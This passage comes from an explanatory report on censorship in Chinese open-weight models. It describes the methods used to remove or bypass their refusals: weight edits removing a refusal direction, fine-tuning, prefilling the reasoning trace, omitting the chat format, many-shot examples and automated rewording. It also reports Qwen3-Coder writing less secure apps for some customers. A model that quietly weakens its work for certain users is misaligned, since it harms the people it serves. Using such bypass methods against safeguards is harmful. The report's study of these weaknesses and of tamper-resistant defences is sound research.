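By late 2026, companies were doing the same with Alibaba's newer models. On 31 October, Interpretic AI released an edited version of Qwen3.8-27B. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) summarises the company's results. Interpretic tested both models on Pan and Xu's 145 questions in Chinese, 113 of which it counted as politically sensitive. Another language model judged 98 of the original model's answers to those 113 questions to be censored, compared with four of the edited model's.

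Interpretic has not named the judge or said whether people checked its decisions, and it describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit". One established way to make such an edit is to build the removal of a direction into the weights. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and v is the unit vector for refusal, the new matrix is

W' = W − vv<sup>T</sup>W

The layer's output is then W'x = Wx − (v·Wx)v, which has no component along v. Editing every matrix that writes to the model's activations in this way has the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs, but the change is saved in the file and needs no further training. It is unknown whether Interpretic used this method.

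Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models for businesses, uses "behavioral unlearning", which is further training intended to make a model lose one behaviour and keep the rest. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, presents the company's results for Qwen3-Coder, a model for writing software, and for the general model Qwen3.6. A third company, Nous Research, used supervised fine-tuning alone to turn Qwen3.8-27B into Arete-27B, which it released on 6 November. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) gives the results. The reported changes are all large:

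| Modified model | Test | Restricted or slanted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic's Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo's Qwen3.6-35B | Hirundo's own 500 questions | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Hirundo's Qwen3-Coder-30B | Hirundo's own 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Arete-27B | 803 English prompts by Nous Research | 22% | 0.9% |

Each company measured its own product, and the tests counted different things, so the rows are not comparable. The two original rates for Qwen3.8-27B, 86.7% and 22%, show how much the language, the questions and the definition matter. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no outside replication of Interpretic's or Hirundo's results as of 1 November. Still, three companies using different methods all report a fall to a few per cent or less, and Naseh and colleagues'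 independent test of R1 1776 also suggests a fall.

The training run was also fairly small. *Arete-27B* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, gives a total of about 52.8 million tokens, including two passes over the same data. DeepSeek used about 280,000 times as many to pre-train R1's base model.

A hobbyist's model card, *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, gives a small counterexample. It describes an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. On 18 questions about subjects that the Communist Party restricts, the same training data brought a Qwen3.6 model to 18 correct answers but brought Qwen3.8-27B only from 10 to 12. An adapter made for Qwen3.6 did just as well on Qwen3.8 without any new training. Qwen3.8-27B still failed the remaining questions, including several about Tiananmen, in all three attempts. Alibaba may have made the newer model's behaviour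 harder to change. But Nous Research changed the same model's answers with more extensive training, so the hobbyist's method or amount of data could also be the reason, and 18 questions are too few to tell.

### Secure code for some customers

Hirundo also claims that removing the political slant fixed an apparently unrelated fault, which was that Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure code for some customers than for others. Hirundo had the model build the same web service many times, changing only the customer named in the system prompt. Off-the-shelf attacks broke into 70% of the apps for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were also more likely than those for a neutral customer to let any user read everyone else's private data. After the edit, these gaps were no longer statistically significant.

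Luria concludes that the weakness was in the weights and that removing the model's alignment with the Communist Party removed the weakness. The first conclusion is reasonable because Hirundo ran the model itself, without a service filter. To support the second, the main comparison would need a control copy of Qwen3-Coder given a similar amount of training on something unrelated to politics. If the gaps shrank in that copy too, the political content of the training would not be the cause. One other comparison in Hirundo's appendix still showed a significant gap between the American contractor and a neutral customer after the edit.

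The test also used a single programming task, which Hirundo chose from 11 because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, accepts the difference but points out that the code was poor for everyone. More than half of the apps failed even in the best case, so users need other safeguards whichever version of the model wrote the code.

### Facts after the refusals are gone

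Interpretic cautions that a substantive answer may still be wrong. Nous Research tested whether answers were substantive and whether they were correct, which makes its study the most informative of the new ones. For each of its 803 prompts, it took two to four facts from a published source and had another model, Grok 4.7, check whether the answer stated, missed or contradicted each one. An answer scored 5 if it stated every fact and 0 if it stated none or contradicted any. Grok 4.7 separately recorded whether the answer adopted the Chinese government's account as its own, and had to quote the phrase where it did. This is a better design than asking a judge which of two answers seems more accurate, because the judge has a list of facts to check against.

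| Model | Average fact score (0 to 5) | Adopted the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.02 | 0.5% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |

Arete-27B was trained with Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, as its teacher. The training closed about 97% of the gap between Qwen and Inkling in adopting the official account, but only about 40% of the gap in stating the facts. GLM 5.3 stated slightly more of the facts than Arete-27B but still adopted the official account in 15% of its answers, so a model can improve on one measure without improving on the other.

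Even the higher score for facts may reflect little new knowledge. An answer that replaces a fact with the official account scores zero, whatever else it says. If all of the original model's official answers scored zero, the other 78% must have averaged 2.32 / 0.78, or about 2.97. Arete-27B averages 2.98 over all its answers, so the whole improvement could have come from raising the official answers to the level of the rest. Some official answers probably scored above zero, because the judge also counted answers as official if they stated the facts and then endorsed the government's conduct. In that case, the other answers improved a little too.

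That would not mean the retraining failed. Arete-27B scores about as well as Muse Glimmer and better than Gemma, two models of similar size that show almost no official framing, so its remaining gap with Inkling may have little to do with censorship. (The other models ran at a setting that allows more random variation, at which Arete-27B scored 2.88 and Qwen 2.24.) But it does mean that a fall in official answers from 22% to 0.9% is a poor guide to how much more a user will learn from the model.

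### A slant in the other direction

None of these tests would easily detect a new bias. Nous Research's score for official framing counts only answers that adopt the Chinese government's account, so an answer that exaggerated China's faults, or repeated an American official position without question, would get the same perfect framing score as a balanced one. It would lose marks for facts only if it left out or contradicted something on the list. Hirundo's questions test for censorship, bias and propaganda, but both companies openly set out to replace one outlook with another. Hirundo calls its edited models "Westernized", and Nous Research describes its aim as reinforcing "Western values".

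Every post-trained model has some outlook, and Nous Research reasonably argues that open weights let people choose among several instead of accepting the one that the leading laboratories share. The company also doesn't claim to have removed every behaviour connected with the old viewpoint. Perplexity makes the more ambitious claim that R1 1776 is "unbiased", which would be true only if the model's errors didn't favour either side. Testing that would require adding questions where Western governments or newspapers have been wrong, or where the evidence supports a Chinese position, to the questions about Tiananmen and Taiwan.

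The old slant may also survive where developers don't check for it. *Guided Intelligence*, a report published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove "information guidance", the party's policy of directing public opinion. This policy covers the choice of facts and emphasis as well as the blocking of subjects, so a test for refusals would miss part of it. The companies' figures of 4% or less seem to conflict with this finding, but they come from questions much like the ones their developers set out to fix.

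The language of the prompts is an obvious thing to check. *Arete-27B* notes that the model's training and test prompts are all in English, while Interpretic asked its political questions only in Chinese. Both companies started from the same Qwen model, and Nous Research has published its prompts, required facts and judge's instructions, so another group could translate them and test both edited models in both languages.

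## Bypassing the behaviour without retraining

Someone who runs an open-weight model can get past most of its political restrictions without changing any weights. With R1, the simplest method is to write the first few words of the model's reasoning for it. R1 then gave full answers to nearly all the prompts it had restricted. Getting true answers is harder, and how much these methods help depends on the model.

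### What the user controls

On a company's chat service, the user supplies only a question, while the company controls the input format, any hidden instructions and the filter. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that a developer cannot impose these controls on people who run the model themselves.

Those people also control the text that the model continues. A language model processes every token in the same way, whether the model generated it or a person typed it. If the user writes the first k tokens of the reasoning trace, the model generates the rest of the trace and the answer a with probability

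P(r<sub>k+1</sub>, …, r<sub>n</sub>, a | q, r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>k</sub>)

Suppose R1 skips its reasoning on 95% of attempts at a question and always gives a restricted response when it does, but gives one only 2% of the time after a full trace. Its overall restriction rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 95%. If the user starts the trace and R1 continues it, the rate falls to 2%.

The user can also leave out the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Post-training teaches a model to refuse within that chat format, so it may be less likely to refuse when the question looks like part of an ordinary document. With the right software, the user can also steer the model's activations or remove a direction from them.

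Customers of a hosted model usually have less control. In May 2025, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* noted that most popular APIs, including those for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok, did not let customers write the start of the model's response, though Anthropic's did. A similar restriction in a closed model would therefore be harder for outsiders to find and bypass.

### Starting the reasoning

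Naseh and colleagues returned to the 10,030 English prompts that R1 had restricted. They started each trace with a short, neutral phrase like those R1 often uses when reasoning about ordinary questions. If R1 still skipped its reasoning, they repeated the phrase.

R1 then fully answered 9,815 of the prompts (97.86%). Of the 215 failures, 13 were plain refusals with no reasoning. In the other 202, R1 reasoned but still gave a refusal or a scripted answer. These cases became slightly more common as the researchers repeated the phrase more often.

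The phrase contained no facts about China and no argument for answering, so it probably worked by getting R1 past the point where it would have closed the trace. "Full" here means only that R1 reasoned and did not refuse or recite a script, not that anyone checked all 9,815 answers for accuracy.

Rager and Bau had reported a similar result on 31 January 2025, days after R1's release. When they asked about the Tiananmen protests, R1 replied that it was not sure how to approach the question and offered to discuss mathematics, coding and logic. When they began its reasoning trace with words implying that it knew the answer, it wrote an account that put the casualties in the thousands.

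That is one example, and its opening was less neutral than the one Naseh and colleagues used. An opening that implies the model knows the answer could also encourage it to invent one. R1's account was broadly correct here, but Naseh and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the reasoning itself bypasses the refusal.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Bau and two colleagues used the technique to search for forbidden subjects. Their software started a model's response as a list of such subjects, then used each item to prompt for more. Since a model might invent items, the software tested each one with ordinary requests and kept it only if the model failed to help with at least half of them.

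In a test on Tulu 3, a model whose public training data covers 36 kinds of request to refuse, the method found 30 of them (the paper's abstract says 31), while simply asking the model found 28. The advantage was much clearer with the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Direct questions did not reveal its political restrictions, but the method found refusals on subjects such as Taiwan, Tibet, protests and the COVID-19 pandemic.

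### Summaries and translations

R1's restriction also depends on the task. Naseh and colleagues gave it English translations of the 1,965 deleted articles from China Digital Times, along with 55 English Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They asked R1 to summarise the texts or translate them into another language, and saw no sign of censorship in either task.

This suggests a narrow trigger. R1 had restricted almost every direct question on many of the same subjects, so a sensitive subject alone is not always enough to cause a restriction. Training could produce this pattern if the developer's examples were mostly questions, as in the question banks that the Chinese standards require.

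But direct questions can't be the only trigger, because R1 also refused 45% of CrowdStrike's requests to write code for Falun Gong. Those requests asked for help for a banned group, while a summary only restates a text the user already has. Users can get R1 to summarise an article about 1989, but that doesn't help someone who doesn't know what happened and so has no article to give it.

### Whether the answers are true

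Casademunt and colleagues made the fullest comparison of these methods in March 2026. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects and had Qwen3-32B answer each five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune the methods and 90 to test them.

To establish the facts, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and split its answers into single claims. They kept a claim if it appeared in at least three answers and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, confirmed it. This gave them more than 1,500 facts. They then collected ten answers per question under each method. Gemini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for honesty, meaning accuracy and completeness, and recorded which facts the answer stated or contradicted.

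The main test used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Method | Honesty, 32B | Facts stated, 32B | Answers with a false claim, 32B | Facts stated, 8B | Answers with a false claim, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 44.9% | 36.6% | 14.1% | 45.4% |
| Having the model continue the user's turn | 37.9 | 46.6% | 40.6% | 8.6% | 14.9% |
| Further training on honesty in general | 52.0 | 55.4% | 32.9% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
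| Instructing the model to be truthful | 52.3 | 57.2% | 35.2% | 17.3% | 36.2% |
| Starting the answer | 53.4 | 52.3% | 29.0% | 21.5% | 48.3% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 55.2 | 61.2% | 23.4% | 24.5% | 57.8% |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 59.5 | 61.8% | 24.8% | 23.0% | 46.4% |
| Leaving out the chat format | 62.9 | 53.5% | 16.9% | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Adding unrelated examples first | 66.1 | 72.3% | 20.7% | 33.7% | 48.4% |
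| GPT-4.1-mini, for reference | 94.0 | 82.0% | 3.9% | 82.0% | 3.9% |

The most effective method for the larger model was to put a series of general questions, with correct answers, before the political one. None of the examples needed to concern China. Even ordinary chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness raised the score notably, so the examples may work mainly by filling the context with earlier conversation. The researchers suggest that censorship training may be weaker in long conversations than in single exchanges. Adding more examples helped only up to a point.

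Further training on honesty worked best for the smaller model, raising its honesty score from 17.2 to 40.2, compared with 34.8 for leaving out the chat format. When the researchers pooled ten answers to each question, they found that the training had raised the share of facts the model stated more often than it contradicted from about 26% to 73%. Although this training changes the weights, its data had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so the model must already have known those facts.

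To test removing the refusal direction, the researchers used public copies of the two models that someone else had edited and lightly retrained. Refusals fell from 6.4% to 0.8% in the larger model and from 17.6% to 0.6% in the smaller one. The larger model also made fewer false claims, but the share of the smaller model's responses with a false claim rose from 45.4% to 57.8%.

Most of the increase in false claims could have come from the edit turning refusals into answers that were about as unreliable as the rest, rather than from the small model becoming less truthful. If its refusals contained no false claims, about 55% of its actual answers contained a false claim before the edit and about 58% did afterwards.

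The choice of questions also put this method at a disadvantage. When selecting them, the researchers gave a refusal 50 points and a false answer close to zero, so they mostly kept questions that drew false answers. They expected that removing the refusal direction would easily have beaten the other methods on questions that the models always refuse. The scores also depend on which facts GPT-4.1-mini judged important, with another AI model as the check.

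### Larger models

The researchers tried the two most effective methods that don't change the model's internals on three larger models. Leaving out the chat format raised the honesty score of R1-0528, DeepSeek's updated R1, from 15.3 to 82.6, and adding examples raised it to 76.9. Qwen3.5-397B's score rose from 27.1 to 75.6 without the chat format and to 50.5 with examples. MiniMax-M2.5's score rose from 26.9 to 74.6 with examples. These gains are larger than those for the two Qwen3 models, so greater size and ability did not make the restriction harder to bypass.

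When R1-0528 had the examples, its reasoning often included a remark that the user had asked a wide range of factual questions. In the summary of their work, Casademunt and colleagues note that this remark usually came before R1 planned the content of its answer, and they take it as a sign that the examples affected its decision to answer truthfully. Their interpretation is plausible, but a reasoning trace is weak evidence of what caused an answer.

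They also report that GLM, Kimi and Xiaomi's MiMo scored well without any of these methods, though Kimi still showed some signs of censorship. The questions were selected to mislead Qwen3-32B, so a model that scores well may still be restricted on other questions.

### False answers that remain

No method removed every falsehood. Even with the best method, 16.9% of the larger Qwen3 model's answers contained a false claim, over four times GPT-4.1-mini's 3.9%. Continuing the user's turn gave the smaller model a slightly lower rate, but mainly because it wrote very little and stated only 8.6% of the facts. Without the chat format, only 5.6% of R1-0528's answers contained a false claim, which is within the margin of error of GPT-4.1-mini's rate.

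Switching on reasoning did not help Qwen3-32B either. It scored 42.1 with reasoning and 42.8 without. The smaller model's scores are less informative because it still wrote out its reasoning when the researchers tried to turn reasoning off.

This differs from the result for the original R1, but the two experiments measured different things. Naseh and colleagues measured whether R1 gave a full answer. In Casademunt and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B already answered more than 93% of the time, so there were few refusals for reasoning to remove. The model's main problem was false answers, and its reasoning could lead to an official claim as easily as to a fact.

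R1-0528 is harder to explain, since it scored only 15.3 with reasoning enabled. Enabling reasoning lets a model write a trace but doesn't force it to, so R1-0528 may often have skipped it. DeepSeek could also have trained the newer version to repeat official claims after a full trace. Starting R1-0528's reasoning for it on the same 90 questions would help distinguish these explanations.

### Asking the model to check its answers

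Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were true. They measured success by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of false answers flagged + share of true answers passed) / 2

A model that guessed at random would score 50%. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its false answers and passed 91.7% of its true ones, for an average score of 86.3%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 91.8% on the same answers. The smaller Qwen3 model scored 83.2% on its own answers, further behind GPT-4.1-mini's 96.3% on that set, because it wrongly flagged 29% of its true answers.

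The researchers got these results by presenting each answer as if another model had written it. When they instead asked the models directly whether their last answer contained errors or bias, the larger model's score fell to 75.3% and the smaller one's to 34.4%. The smaller model reported problems more often after true answers than after false ones.

The test also left out answers that were partly true and partly false, which are common on political subjects and harder to judge. A user could still use this ability by asking a question several times and having the model check its answers. Even without any bypass, Qwen3-32B's ten answers to each question stated 69% of the facts more often than they contradicted them.

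### Rewording a refused request

People who use a hosted service can still reword their requests. Liu and colleagues tested this with 144 requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as manipulating an election or censoring the press. When a model refused a request, software tried up to 64 rewordings meant to keep the same goal, and another model judged whether any had succeeded.

In English, the search recovered 74.5% of the refusals by the four Chinese models, compared with 65.9% in Chinese and 60.2% in French. For the four American models, it recovered 40.7% in English, with individual models ranging from 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.4% for GPT-4o.

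Models that refused more often were not harder to bypass. In the study's separate comparison of 58 similar requests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max each refused 87.9%. Yet in the larger test, rewording overcame 67.6% of Qwen's refusals, about eight times the rate for Claude. This shows that a high refusal rate does not guarantee robustness, though with only eight models, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship between the two.

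Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary. The requests were for help with repression, so the recovery rates may not apply to questions about political history. The models also ran without reasoning. "Rewording" understates the changes, since the software could use invented personas and disguised text that an ordinary user would be unlikely to try.

### A barrier that few people cross

A restriction can be easy to bypass and still work on most people. Liu and colleagues make this point using the political scientist Margaret Roberts's idea of friction. In 2017 testimony to the USCC, a US congressional commission, Roberts described friction as a "tax on information" that makes people spend more time or money to get it. Roberts's main example was the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites in China. People can get around it with a virtual private network, but according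 to China Books Review's *Behind the Great Firewall*, Roberts found that only 30% of Chinese internet users knew of the firewall and 5% had ever got past it.

Cost is only part of the reason. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, some of whom received free tools to bypass the firewall for 18 months. Free access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive information. Students who were also encouraged for four months to visit blocked foreign news sites read more of it, and kept doing so after the encouragement ended. Their knowledge and beliefs changed substantially, but little of what they learned spread to other students.

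By the same logic, most people who ask a chatbot about Taiwan will read the answer and move on. They won't write the start of the model's reasoning for it, and many won't realise that anything is missing. The comparison has limits, because rewording a question takes seconds and people outside China can easily look the subject up elsewhere.

Friction also works less well when people notice it. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram, more people evaded the firewall and began using other sites that had been blocked for years. In a 2018 interview with The Monkey Cage, *China Is Weaponizing Online Distraction*, Roberts explained that visible censorship signals that the government has something to hide. A canned refusal is visible, but a fluent official statement may not be, so R1's scripted answers may deter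 more people from looking further than its refusals do.

Everyone who wants to cross the firewall needs a way through it, but with open weights, one company can retrain a model and publish the result for everyone. Whether users encounter the canned refusals then depends largely on which version a developer builds into a product, and those users may never know that the developer had a choice.

### Attempts to make restrictions last

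Refusals that guard against weapons, crime and abuse have the same weakness in open-weight models. Most research on lasting restrictions focuses on these dangers, but the methods could also apply to political subjects.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* describes a simple defence against users who start a model's response for it. Earlier work trained models to produce a special reset token to abandon a response that had begun badly. This could help on a hosted service, but the software on a user's own machine may not act on the token.

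Tamper-resistant training goes further and tries to make a safeguard survive changes to the weights. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attack during training and adjusts the original weights so that the attack fails. In simplified form, training reduces

L<sub>use</sub>(θ) + λ L<sub>guard</sub>(A(θ))

where θ is the weights and A(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack. The first term measures how badly the model does ordinary work, the second measures how badly the safeguard holds after the attack, and λ sets the balance between them. The weakness is that the real attack may differ from the simulated one.

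According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), methods meant to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have tended to hide it instead of removing it. Further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. Newer proposals seek mathematical guarantees, but nobody has demonstrated them on models as large as today's leading models.

It is also hard to tell which defences are best. *TamperBench* (2026) found that researchers had proposed dozens but tested them against different attacks and with different measures. For a fair comparison, it put 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences, through the same nine kinds of tampering. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, calls built-in safeguards promising but early-stage.

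Developers can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training data, so that there is less for an attacker to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, some trained on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered text resisted hostile retraining much better than models that relied on safeguards added afterwards, and kept their other abilities.

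But a model doesn't need to have learned something in training if it can look it up. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that models increasingly search the web and combine what they find. A model with no background in a subject might use this material less well, as a human novice would, but the paper reports no known direct test of this in large models.

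Filtering the training data would make a political restriction much harder to bypass, because writing the start of the model's reasoning or steering the model cannot recover facts it never learned. Alibaba evidently did not filter Qwen3's data this thoroughly, since the model could state most of the missing facts after training on unrelated data. Technical material on biological threats is fairly specialised, but the events of 1989 appear in news reports, biographies and general histories, so removing every account of them would probably leave gaps in much of what the model learned about modern China. Even then, a user could give the model an article about the protests and ask for a summary.
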